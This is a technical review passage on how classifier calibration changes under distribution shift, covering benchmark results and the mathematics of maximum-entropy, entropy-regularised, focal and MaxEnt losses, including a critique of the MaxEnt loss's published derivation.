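Hekler and colleagues then tested the six models on 97 shifted sets: 19 corruptions at five severities each, plus ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. As severity increased, the older models went from overconfident to very overconfident. The newer models also lost accuracy, but their ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, ECE rose sharply for the older models and stayed roughly the same for the newer ones.

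A shift can improve calibration when a classifier is underconfident on clean data. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.77 on clean images, so it is underconfident by 0.09. On shifted images, its accuracy falls to 0.70 and its average confidence to 0.67. Confidence falls less than accuracy, as it does with an older model, but here this reduces the underconfidence to 0.03. The classifier is better calibrated on the shifted images, although its error rate has more than doubled, from 0.14 to 0.30.

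The same arithmetic explains why post-hoc calibration (any correction after training) can make these models' calibration worse on shifted images. An underconfident classifier needs a temperature below one. Suppose this raises confidence to 0.86 on clean images, matching accuracy, and to 0.77 on shifted images. Confidence on the shifted images then goes from 0.03 too low to 0.07 too high.

Hekler and colleagues measured something close to this. On clean images, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. On corrupted images, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no correction. More elaborate corrections also failed at these severities. Post-hoc calibration still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but harmed it on ImageNet-A. It helped ResNet-50 and the ViT, which were overconfident to begin with,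 on both sets. No correction changed Swin Transformer's calibration much.

Even so, after correction the newer models had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift. But the study included only six models, too few to tell which change in design or training caused the underconfidence.

### Medical and satellite images

Results on medical images give a strong hint that the cause lies in the training. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four kinds of medical image, then applied 15 corruptions to one of the datasets, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, so the favourable pattern seen on ImageNet disappeared even though the designs were the same. Hekler and colleagues attribute that pattern to training methods, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images. They did not vary these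 factors one at a time, so this remains a hypothesis.

Calibration fails much more severely on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Most were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, or on everyday photographs. The researchers kept the encoders fixed and trained a linear classifier on top of each. On clean images, averaged over four datasets, accuracy was 0.84 and ECE was below 0.04 for each group of encoders. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the images.

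At cloud severity 3, average accuracy was 0.34 and all but one encoder had an ECE above 0.2. At cloud severity 5, average accuracy was 0.15 and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Motion blur was much milder. At severity 3, average accuracy was still 0.66 and 13 of the 16 encoders had an ECE below 0.2. Lehmann and colleagues also report that almost every model was overconfident, with average confidence exceeding average accuracy by a margin that grew with severity. Temperature scaling on clean images made no useful difference. At cloud severity 3, it changed the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images.

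The most extreme figures, at severity 5, need careful interpretation because the clouds cover the whole image and may leave little to classify. In that case, any prediction that is not nearly uniform will be overconfident. But high confidence on a picture of clouds is still a mistake that matters in practice. Refusing to answer the least confident 10% of cases, a common safeguard, no longer improved accuracy under strong corruption.

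Among the satellite encoders, the ranking by ECE on clean images had almost no relation to the ranking at cloud severity 3 (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no association). Choosing the best-calibrated encoder on clean data would therefore have been little better than choosing at random. These results also weaken a conclusion from 2021, when Minderer and colleagues found that the model families with the best calibration on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on shifted versions of it.

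### Vision-language and text models

CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies an image by measuring its similarity to a short written description of each class, so it needs no labelled examples of the new task. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.4% over ten datasets for this kind of classification, with 9.1% on satellite images. Whether the model is overconfident or underconfident depends on how one turns the similarities into probabilities. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), the raw similarities of CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, give nearly uniform probabilities and so are badly underconfident. A small temperature corrects this, but one that is too small would make the model overconfident.

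Models that answer in words can be overconfident even without a shift. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, answered 55.6% of 2,000 questions about photographs correctly with an average confidence of 0.999, giving an ECE of 0.443. Part of this overconfidence may come from the way the study combined the probabilities of the words in short answers. A model with such high confidence cannot become noticeably more confident under a shift, so its calibration can only follow its accuracy.

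Under shift, a text classifier's confidence can also become worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested this in models that find names in financial text, using the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 would be pure guessing). For one model, this fell from 0.92 on familiar text to between 0.61 and 0.64 on two kinds of new text. A second model, which generates its answers, kept more of its ability to flag errors, but its probabilities were already very overconfident on familiar text, and their ECE was between 0.36 and 0.41 on all the test sets.

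The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise describes the remaining miscalibration of modern networks as mostly overconfidence. For language models, though, much of the miscalibration cannot be attributed to a change in the inputs.

### When people disagree about the label

Measured calibration can also change when the inputs stay the same and only the labels change. Suppose 60% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 40% call it a dog. If the label is the majority vote, a classifier that always predicts the majority choice for such images is always right, so its calibrated confidence is 1. If the label is one randomly chosen person's opinion, the same classifier is right 60% of the time, so its calibrated confidence is 0.6.

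Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much this matters using two datasets with many human judgements per example. CIFAR-10H has about 51 judgements for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each pair of sentences, on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the human judgements on half of the test set, then compared their Brier scores against the human judgements on the other half.

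The temperature fitted to single labels did worse in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gap was 0.002 to 0.003 for images and 0.045 to 0.134 for text. Matching the human judgements required a temperature about 1.3 times as high for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for text.

Some gap was to be expected, because the second temperature was fitted to the very quantity used for scoring. The large gaps for text probably also have another cause, as the ECE figures suggest:

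| Model and data | ECE, temperature from single labels | ECE, temperature from human judgements | Brier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| DistilBERT, ChaosNLI (SNLI part) | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| DistilBERT, ChaosNLI (MNLI part) | 0.241 | 0.041 | 0.134 |

A temperature fitted to single labels gives poor ECE on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI for all three language models in the study. Label disagreement alone should not cause this, because ECE here compares confidence with the single most common label. The likely reason is that ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous sentence pairs, so the inputs have changed as well as the labels. The image result better isolates the effect of label disagreement, which is small there.

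Dogah also suggests that the gap grows with model size, but the evidence is weak. On the SNLI part, the gap rose only from 0.045 for the smallest model to 0.053 for the largest, while accuracy fell from 75% to 53%. On the MNLI part, the order was reversed.

### How general is the claim that shift causes overconfidence?

The measurements suggest that when a shift makes a classifier less accurate, its confidence usually falls by less than its accuracy. This happened in the older and newer ImageNet models and in almost all the satellite encoders. Whether the classifier ends up overconfident depends on how overconfident or underconfident it was before the shift and how far its accuracy fell. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even on severely shifted images.

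The claim covers only harmful shifts, because benchmarks contain only those. Corruptions remove information, ImageNet-A was selected for difficulty, and WILDS left out shifts that caused no loss of accuracy. None of these benchmarks tests what happens when a classifier moves to easier inputs.

ECE alone also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. An ECE of 0.05 can result from either, and the two call for opposite corrections. The newer ImageNet models show that underconfidence on familiar data can protect against overconfidence under shift. But it also worsens calibration on clean images, where ConvNeXt had more than twice the ECE of the older ViT. Any training loss that lowers confidence in advance faces the same trade-off.

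## The maximum-entropy principle and the losses built on it

Several losses that lower confidence in advance draw on the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes set out in two 1957 papers. When we know only a few facts about a probability distribution, such as its mean, Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution with the largest entropy among those that fit the facts. Any other choice would be more definite than the facts justify. If we know only that the probabilities sum to one, the rule gives the uniform distribution.

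### The exponential solution

Take K classes with the numbers 1 to K, and suppose we know that the average class number is m. We want the probabilities pₖ that maximise the entropy while summing to one and having mean m. The standard method gives each constraint a weight, its Lagrange multiplier, and looks for a stationary point of

−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ − α(Σₖ pₖ − 1) − λ(Σₖ k pₖ − m).

The derivative with respect to pₖ is zero when

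−log pₖ − 1 − α − λk = 0.

Solving for pₖ gives an exponential, or Gibbs, distribution:

pₖ = exp(−λk) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ exp(−λj).

The multiplier α makes the probabilities sum to one, and λ is chosen to give the distribution mean m. Entropy is strictly concave, so this stationary point is the only maximum. The formula is a softmax with logits −λk. Each further constraint adds a term to the exponent. For example, a constraint on the variance adds a multiple of k². The MaxEnt loss starts from this form.

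With three classes and a mean of 1.7, write r for exp(−λ). The probabilities are then proportional to 1, r and r², and the mean is 1.7 when

1.3r² + 0.3r − 0.7 = 0.

The positive solution is r = 0.627, so λ is about 0.466 and the probabilities are about 0.495, 0.310 and 0.195. Their entropy is 1.03. The distribution (0.65, 0, 0.35) also has a mean of 1.7, but its entropy is only 0.65, because it gives class 2 zero probability even though the constraint doesn't require it.

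If the mean is 2, the equation becomes r² = 1, so λ is zero and the answer is uniform. The uniform distribution already has a mean of 2, so the constraint doesn't change the answer.

### A guarantee about the worst case

The appeal to modesty is not the only argument for the principle. Suppose the true class probabilities are some unknown q with the right mean. If we predict the maximum-entropy distribution, our expected cross-entropy loss is

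−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = Σₖ qₖ(λk + log Z) = λm + log Z.

This depends on q only through its mean, so the loss is the same for every q that meets the constraint (1.03 in the example). Because cross-entropy is strictly proper, any other prediction has a higher loss when the maximum-entropy distribution is the true one, so its worst-case loss is above 1.03. The maximum-entropy prediction therefore has the smallest worst-case loss over all distributions that satisfy the constraints.

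A rival prediction with the same mean shows the difference:

| True probabilities | Loss of (0.495, 0.310, 0.195) | Loss of (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0, 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| 0.495, 0.310, 0.195 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 0.30, 0.70, 0 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

The guarantee covers cross-entropy but does not ensure calibration. The maximum-entropy prediction picks class 1 with a confidence of 0.495. This prediction is underconfident in the first row, where it is right 65% of the time, and overconfident in the last row, where it is right 30% of the time, even though the constraint holds exactly in both.

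It also depends on the constraint being true in the data where we use the prediction. If the mean there is μ, the loss is 0.238 + 0.466μ. For example, if the mean is 1.7 in the training data and 2.3 in the new data, the loss is 1.31, while the uniform prediction has a loss of 1.10. In this example, the uniform prediction is better whenever the new mean exceeds about 1.85. Label shift can easily make such a constraint false. Wang and colleagues' method for covariate shift uses a version of the same minimax argument.

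### Ordinary classifiers already maximise entropy

Constraints can also involve the inputs. In *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (1996), Adam Berger, Stephen Della Pietra and Vincent Della Pietra used this idea for language tasks. They required the model's average for each feature to match the average in the training data. For a classifier with input features x and labels written as zeros and a one, a common version of the constraint is

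Σᵢ xᵢ pₖ(xᵢ) = Σᵢ xᵢ yᵢₖ, for every class k.

If one feature is always 1, this includes requiring the average predicted probability of each class to equal its frequency in the training set.

Maximising the average entropy of the predictions under these constraints gives pₖ(x) proportional to exp(wₖ · x), which is logistic regression. The weights wₖ are the Lagrange multipliers with their signs reversed. The usual way to fit the model, minimising the cross-entropy, gives the same solution, because the gradient with respect to wₖ is Σᵢ xᵢ(pₖ(xᵢ) − yᵢₖ), which is zero exactly when the constraints hold.

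A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy is a maximum-entropy model, so its predictions are as uncertain as the constraints allow. It can still be badly overconfident, because the constraints may allow no uncertainty. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes perfectly. Any probability given to a wrong class then shifts the weighted feature totals in the same direction along the normal to the boundary, so the shifts can't cancel. Only the labels themselves satisfy the constraints, and their entropy is zero. Soudry and colleagues found that the weights grow without bound in this case. Getting less confident predictions requires relaxing the constraints or changing the loss.

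### Entropy regularisation

The most direct change is to reward entropy during training. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) studied this loss in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*:

loss = −log p_y − β H(p).

The number β sets the strength of the reward. Unlike in Jaynes's problem, no constraint determines its value, so practitioners have to choose it.

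The reward puts a finite limit on confidence. With two classes and an example whose label is certain, the derivative of the loss is zero when

p log(p/(1 − p)) = 1/β,

where p is the probability of the true class. The logarithm is the gap between the two logits. For β = 0.1 the best gap is about 10, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.99995. For β = 1 it is about 1.3, a confidence of 0.78. A weak reward thus stops the logits from growing forever but may stop them too late to improve calibration much, and a strong one makes the network doubtful about examples that are perfectly clear.

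Entropy regularisation also shifts predictions for ambiguous examples. If the true probability is 0.8, the prediction that minimises the expected loss is 0.778 for β = 0.1 and 0.655 for β = 1. The regularised loss is therefore not proper, and even a model with unlimited training data would be underconfident.

Label smoothing has a similar purpose but limits confidence more strictly. Its penalty grows without bound as any class probability approaches zero, while the entropy reward is at most β log K. With two classes and λ = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.95.

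### Entropic-scale losses

Macêdo (2022), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses*, took a different route to high-entropy outputs. The first of these losses, the isotropy maximization loss or IsoMax, gives each class a learned point in the network's feature space, called a prototype. The logit of a class is minus the distance dₖ from the input's features to that prototype. During training, a constant E, the entropic scale, multiplies all the logits:

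loss = −log [exp(−E d_y) / Σⱼ exp(−E dⱼ)].

After training, the constant is removed and the probabilities come from the plain distances.

Suppose an input is at distance 1 from the correct prototype and 1.5 from two others. With a scale of E = 10, the confidence used in the training loss is 0.99, so training does little to separate the prototypes further. Removing the scale after training lowers the confidence at the same distances to 0.45 but, like temperature scaling, doesn't change accuracy.

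Macêdo cites Jaynes only as motivation. Training never computes the entropy, and Macêdo says in the thesis that the method cannot be assumed to reach the maximum. How much the entropy rises depends strongly on the chosen scale. In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), networks trained on photographs of house numbers showed no increase in entropy at a scale of 1, a medium increase at 3 and nearly the largest possible entropy at 10.

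Removing a scale of 10 is the same arithmetic as applying a temperature of 10 to the trained logits. The follow-up with the same main title, *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), nevertheless describes the method as completely different from temperature calibration. It does differ in one respect, because the constant is fixed before training and influences what the network learns. But fixing it in advance is a weakness for calibration, since the constant isn't tied to the network's accuracy. Nearly uniform probabilities over ten classes give a confidence not far above 0.1, which is much too low for a classifier that is usually right.

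The method was designed to detect unrelated inputs, a task for which only the ranking of the entropies matters. *Distinction Maximization Loss* (2022) reports results for DisMax, a later loss in the family that adds a fitted temperature to obtain usable probabilities. For a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, the chance of ranking a familiar image above a scene in the unrelated LSUN dataset rose from 0.947 with an ordinary softmax loss to 0.984 with DisMax. DisMax also uses a new detection score, so the loss alone may not explain the gain. Calibration did not improve along with detection, as ECE on familiar images was practically unchanged at 0.0043 for the ordinary loss and 0.0045 for DisMax.

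### Focal loss and its link to entropy

Focal loss came from object detection, where easy background examples vastly outnumber the objects. Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 to keep those examples from dominating training:

focal loss = −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y.

With γ = 0, focal loss is cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an example whose true class has a predicted probability of 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its cross-entropy loss, and one at 0.5 contributes a quarter.

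Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues proposed it as a calibration method in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) and connected it to entropy. Let q be the true class probabilities, so that the expected focal loss is −Σₖ qₖ(1 − pₖ)^γ log pₖ. For γ ≥ 1, Bernoulli's inequality says that (1 − pₖ)^γ is at least 1 − γpₖ, which gives

focal loss ≥ −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ + γ Σₖ qₖ pₖ log pₖ.

No qₖ exceeds one, and pₖ log pₖ is never positive. Replacing qₖ by one in the last sum can therefore only lower the right-hand side:

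focal loss ≥ cross-entropy − γH(p).

The paper's main text states this as

focal loss ≥ KL(q‖p) − γH(p),

where KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of q. It measures the extra loss from predicting p when the truth is q. Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, restate the bound for every γ ≥ 0 with the same proof, but Bernoulli's inequality reverses for γ between 0 and 1, so the proof does not cover those values.

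The right-hand side is the entropy-regularised loss with β = γ, and Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that focal loss adds an entropy reward. The bound alone doesn't establish this, because the two sides can be far apart. For example, with two classes and γ = 2, if the label is certain and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, focal loss is 0.001 and the right-hand side is −0.54. The minima also differ when the label is certain. The entropy-regularised loss is lowest at a confidence below one, while focal loss, like cross-entropy, keeps falling until the confidence reaches one.

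What focal loss does change is the speed. Mukhoti and colleagues show that its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p,

where p is the probability of the true class. For γ = 2, this factor is 1.22 at p = 0.1 but only 0.03 at p = 0.9. Training pushes harder on examples the network gets badly wrong and almost stops pushing on those it already classifies with confidence.

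With two classes and a large logit gap s, the wrong class has a probability of about exp(−s), so cross-entropy is about exp(−s) and focal loss about exp(−(γ + 1)s). Under gradient descent, the gap still grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, but focal loss divides that growth by γ + 1. This fits measurements by Mukhoti and colleagues on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The last layer's weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250.

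### How focal loss distorts probabilities

The price appears when labels are uncertain. Suppose an input belongs to class 1 with a probability of 0.8, and let γ = 1. The expected focal loss of predicting p is

−0.8(1 − p) log p − 0.2p log(1 − p).

At the correct value, p = 0.8, this is 0.293. The minimum is at p ≈ 0.686, where the loss is 0.254. A network that minimises focal loss perfectly therefore gives the wrong probability. Larger values of γ make the error worse, as a comparison of the minimisers for two classes shows:

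| Loss | Best prediction if the true probability is 0.8 | Best prediction if the label is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 1 |
| Label smoothing, λ = 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Entropy regularisation, β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.59 | 1 |

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the minimiser of the focal loss keeps the classes in the right order, so the distortion does not reduce accuracy in principle. They also found a formula that undoes the distortion by dividing each predicted probability pₖ by g(pₖ) and rescaling the results to sum to one. For the prediction (0.686, 0.314) with γ = 1, division gives 1.198 and 0.299, and rescaling returns 0.80 and 0.20.

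For two classes, the distortion is almost the same as applying a temperature. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (Shah, Cardone and Dytso, 2026) proved that the minimiser lies between the true probabilities at temperatures γ and γ + 1. In the example with γ = 1, the minimiser is between 0.667 and 0.8. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) found that a temperature of about 0.95γ + 0.85 matches the distortion to within 0.001. With three or four classes, the closest temperature is lower for the same γ, and the match is much rougher, with errors of up to 0.08.

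The direction of the error can also vary when there are more classes. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that the minimiser of focal loss is underconfident whenever its top probability lies between 0.5 and 1, but it can be slightly overconfident when there are many classes and all the probabilities are low. Shah and colleagues describe a general pattern in which focal loss lowers large probabilities and raises middling ones, but may lower very small ones further. Very small probabilities are never lowered with two classes, and they conjecture that the same is true with three. It can happen with four. For example, if three classes have a true probability of about 0.333 each and a fourth has 0.00103, focal loss with γ = 1 predicts 0.00100 for the fourth.

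The minimiser in that example has slightly lower entropy than the true distribution, so the entropy claim needs a condition. Shah and colleagues proved that the minimiser's entropy is at least that of the true distribution as long as focal loss does not shrink the smallest probabilities, which a large enough γ ensures. As γ tends to infinity, the prediction becomes uniform.

### When the distortion helps

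These results apply to a network that has learned the exact minimiser, and Shah and colleagues tested a case close to this ideal. They reduced 60,000 images of handwritten digits to two coarse features with four values each, then trained a network using focal loss with γ = 1 to predict whether the digit was a 1. With only 16 possible inputs, the network had thousands of examples per input on average and little chance to memorise labels. Its outputs were within 0.017 of the underconfident probabilities that the theory predicts.

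Large image networks, by contrast, can memorise the single label of each training photograph. Komisarenko and Kull argue that focal loss helps because its underconfidence offsets this overfitting. If a network trained with cross-entropy needs a temperature of about 2, and focal loss has the effect of a temperature of 2, the errors roughly cancel.

Their experiments with ResNet-50 networks show the balance shifting as γ rises. The best temperature, chosen for the lowest ECE on validation images, falls below one once the network is underconfident:

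| γ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

No value of γ suits all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, γ = 3 was too high, and γ = 7 also reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%. Mukhoti and colleagues had found γ = 3 about right for the same network and dataset, with a best temperature of 1.1, but their cross-entropy network was more overconfident to begin with and needed a temperature of 2.5. The γ that works can therefore change with even small differences in training.

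Network size and the amount of training data affect the best γ as one would expect if two errors are cancelling. On CIFAR-10, Charoenphakdee and colleagues got the lowest ECE with γ = 0 for a network of 8 layers, γ = 1 for 20 layers and γ = 2 for 110 layers. When they gave the largest network only a tenth of the training data, γ = 3 was best. Focal loss was worse than cross-entropy on most of the 30 other datasets they tested. With label smoothing, which already lowers confidence, every increase in γ was harmful.

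Mukhoti and colleagues' own results include a clear failure:

| Dataset and network | ECE (%), cross-entropy | ECE (%), γ = 3 | Cross-entropy after temperature scaling | γ = 3 after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 | 1.48 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 5.13 | 3.42 | 1.97 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 | 1.87 | 5.48 | 1.87 |
| Film-review sentiment, Tree-LSTM | 7.37 | 16.05 | 2.62 | 1.78 |

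On the film reviews, focal loss more than doubled the ECE, and the best temperature was 0.5, a sign of strong underconfidence. Komisarenko and Kull's account predicts nearly the same temperature. With two classes, focal loss with γ = 3 acts like a temperature of about 3.7, and the best temperature for the cross-entropy network was only 1.8, so the predicted temperature for the focal-loss network is 1.8/3.7, or about 0.49.

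The last two columns show that on CIFAR-10, a single temperature fitted after ordinary training did as well as focal loss. On the other datasets in the table, focal loss kept an advantage after temperature scaling, so it can improve more than the overall level of confidence.

Mukhoti and colleagues also proposed a version, FLSD-53, to reduce the dependence on γ. It uses γ = 5 when the true class has a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. It reduced the film-review error to 9.19%, which was still worse than cross-entropy.

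These ECE figures are all for familiar data. Mukhoti and colleagues tested shifted inputs by measuring whether entropy distinguishes clean CIFAR-10 images from images with the strongest level of Gaussian noise. For a 110-layer network, the chance of ranking a noisy image as more uncertain than a clean one rose from 0.78 with cross-entropy to 0.82 with γ = 3 and 0.85 with FLSD-53. But many noisy images still show a recognisable object, and a calibrated classifier should stay confident about those it can classify reliably. Higher entropy on those images also improves the score, so the score cannot show whether focal loss lowers confidence by the right amount.

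## How the MaxEnt loss is constructed, and whether its derivation holds

With focal loss or entropy regularisation, the user sets γ or β to control how strongly training limits confidence. Neo and colleagues wanted the training data to guide that choice. Their MaxEnt loss adds terms to focal loss based on the mean and variance of the training labels. A short calculation before training gives the weights of these terms, the Lagrange multipliers, but users still choose γ by hand.

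### Why the training labels might help

The type and severity of the shift a classifier will face are not known in advance. Neo and colleagues argue that any extra information available during training is therefore worth using, and they use the class frequencies. If all classes are equally common in the training set, they expect the classifier's predictions to be closer to uniform, especially as inputs move away from the training data. More generally, they want predictions on unfamiliar inputs to stay near the maximum-entropy distribution that fits the training labels.

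This is a sensible aim for an input that has lost all its information, such as a photograph of nothing but fog, because the class frequencies are then the best available prediction. It is less obviously right for a slightly blurred photograph of a cat, which still contains information about its class.

To turn the frequencies into constraints, Neo and colleagues number the classes and treat the number as a quantity with a mean and a variance. In their illustration, ten equally common classes have a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 8.25. Raising the required mean moves probability towards higher-numbered classes. Raising the required variance above 8.25 moves probability from the middle of the list to both ends. The resulting distribution has a larger variance than the uniform distribution but lower entropy.

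A mean of 4.5 implies that the classes are numbered from 0 to 9, but elsewhere in the paper they are numbered from 1 to K, which would give a mean of 5.5. *FER-C*, a study of facial expression recognition by Neo and Chen (2023), gives a mean of 3.6 for eight equally common classes. The correct mean is 3.5 if the numbering starts at 0 and 4.5 if it starts at 1. The numbering matters, even though these look like small slips.

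### The three forms

Take three classes, A, B and C, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a training set and have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Write k for a class number and pₖ for the predicted probability of that class. The mean form of the loss is

focal loss + λ_μ [(Σₖ k pₖ − μ_G) + (Σₖ k pₖ − μ_L)].

The global mean μ_G is the average class number in the training set, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7. The local mean μ_L is the average class number according to the example's own label. For an ordinary label, this is the number of the true class, such as 3 for an example of class C. If label smoothing spreads a tenth of the label's probability evenly over all the classes, the local mean for an example of class A rises from 1 to 1.1.

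The global term is supposed to keep predictions close to the overall class frequencies, while the local term ties them to the label. For an example of class C, the global target is 1.7 and the local target is 3, so no prediction can meet both.

The variance form uses squared class numbers:

focal loss + λ_v [(Σₖ k² pₖ − s_G) + (Σₖ k² pₖ − s_L)].

Neo and colleagues call s_G and s_L variances, but they are averages of k², where k is the class number. In the example, s_G is 3.5, while the variance of the class numbers is 0.61. Using averages of k² assumes that the mean is unknown.

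The combined form keeps the two mean terms and adds constraints on the actual variance, measured around the mean μ:

focal loss + the mean terms + λ_v [(Σₖ (k − μ)² pₖ − σ²_G) + (Σₖ (k − μ)² pₖ − σ²_L)].

Later papers use a simpler version of the loss that keeps only the global mean term. Neo and Chen apply it to facial expressions, and a student abstract by Neo applies it to graph neural networks, which classify data made of nodes and links.

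### Solving for the multipliers

The program first computes the global and local targets from the labels alone and solves for the multipliers. It then holds the multipliers fixed and runs ordinary mini-batch gradient descent on the chosen form of the loss. The procedure requires no shifted or unrelated inputs.

For the mean constraint, the multiplier is the λ that gives the Gibbs distribution exp(−λk)/Z the required mean. In other words, it solves

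g(λ) = Σₖ k exp(−λk)/Z − μ_G = 0.

The Newton–Raphson method finds the solution by following the slope of g. It repeatedly replaces λ with

λ − g(λ)/g′(λ).

*DSAC-C* (Neo and Chen, 2023), which applies similar constraints to reinforcement learning, shows that the derivative g′ is minus the variance of the distribution. The example starts from λ = 0, where the distribution is uniform with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.667. Since g(0) is 0.3, the first step gives λ = 0.3/0.667 = 0.45. At that value the mean is 1.710 and the variance is 0.604, so the second step adds 0.016 and gives λ = 0.466, which is correct to three decimals.

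The combined form requires solving two equations together for two multipliers. In the example, the multipliers are 0.490 for the mean and −0.053 for the variance, and the resulting Gibbs distribution exactly matches the class frequencies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It always matches them with three classes, because the mean, the variance and the requirement that probabilities sum to one determine all three probabilities. With more classes, many distributions share the same mean and variance, and the Gibbs distribution generally differs from the class frequencies.

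Computing the multipliers takes only a moment on an ordinary processor, and each training step then needs only a few extra sums. Neo and colleagues present computing the multipliers automatically as one of their main contributions, since users don't have to find them by trial and error.

The published algorithm leaves open whether the mean must equal μ_G or may also be lower. Neo and colleagues write the constraints as upper limits. If μ_G were 2.3 instead of 1.7, the uniform distribution would satisfy that limit and the multiplier would be zero, whereas solving g(λ) = 0 gives −0.466. Their pseudocode repeats the Newton step only while g(λ) is above a tiny positive tolerance. Read literally and started at λ = 0, it would stop at once in this case and return zero. But their illustration shows distributions shifting towards high class numbers when the required mean is above 4.5, which only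 happens if the constraint is an equality.

### A focal loss that ignores the label

The following checks cover only the published equations and do not come from the paper. The code that Neo and colleagues released may compute something different.

The derivation starts by rewriting focal loss. Neo and colleagues define it as −Σₖ (1 − pₖ)^γ log pₖ. For γ = 1, multiplying out the bracket gives

−Σₖ log pₖ − H(p),

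which they describe as cross-entropy minus the entropy of the prediction. The algebra is correct, but the first part is not cross-entropy. Both cross-entropy and focal loss use only the probability of the true class, whereas this formula sums over all classes and never refers to the label.

Suppose the model predicts 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the cat example. If the animal really is a cat, the cross-entropy is 0.41, the focal loss with γ = 1 is 0.14, and cross-entropy minus entropy is −0.42. The published formula gives 3.39 whether the animal is a cat, a dog or a horse. Its value is lowest for a uniform prediction, whatever the true class is.

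This is probably a notation error. Neo includes the label in the focal loss in the student abstract, and a network trained without labels could not reach the accuracies in the main paper. The calculations below therefore use the ordinary focal loss.

Restoring the label removes the stated identity, though. For γ = 1, the ordinary focal loss is

−log p_y + p_y log p_y,

and the second part is only one of the K terms that make up −H(p). What remains is the inequality of Mukhoti and colleagues, which doesn't turn focal loss into the entropy problem for which the Newton–Raphson step finds the multipliers.

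### What happens to the targets

Gradient descent responds only to how the loss changes when the predictions change. The targets μ_G and μ_L are constants, so they drop out of the gradient. From the two mean terms, all that remains is

2λ_μ Σₖ k pₖ.

Replacing the global mean of 1.7 with 100 while keeping the multiplier at 0.466 would change the reported loss but not the trained network, because the global mean only adds a constant to the loss. The linear term always pushes the predicted mean in the same direction, whereas the push from a squared penalty such as (Σₖ k pₖ − μ_G)² would weaken near the target and reverse beyond it.

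The local mean also drops out, which removes the label from the term. As published, the local term therefore has exactly the same effect on training as the global one, and including it only doubles the multiplier. The same is true of the variance form. The combined form might be an exception, but only if μ in the local variance term stands for the example's own class number, and Neo and colleagues use μ for both the local and global values.

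Constants also drop out of the Lagrangian in Jaynes's original problem, but this does no harm there. The target still affects the solution through the multiplier, which is set so that the constraint holds at the optimum. However, a multiplier makes the constraint hold only for the function it was calculated for. The MaxEnt method calculates the multiplier by maximising entropy without inputs or labels, then uses it in a training loss that contains both.

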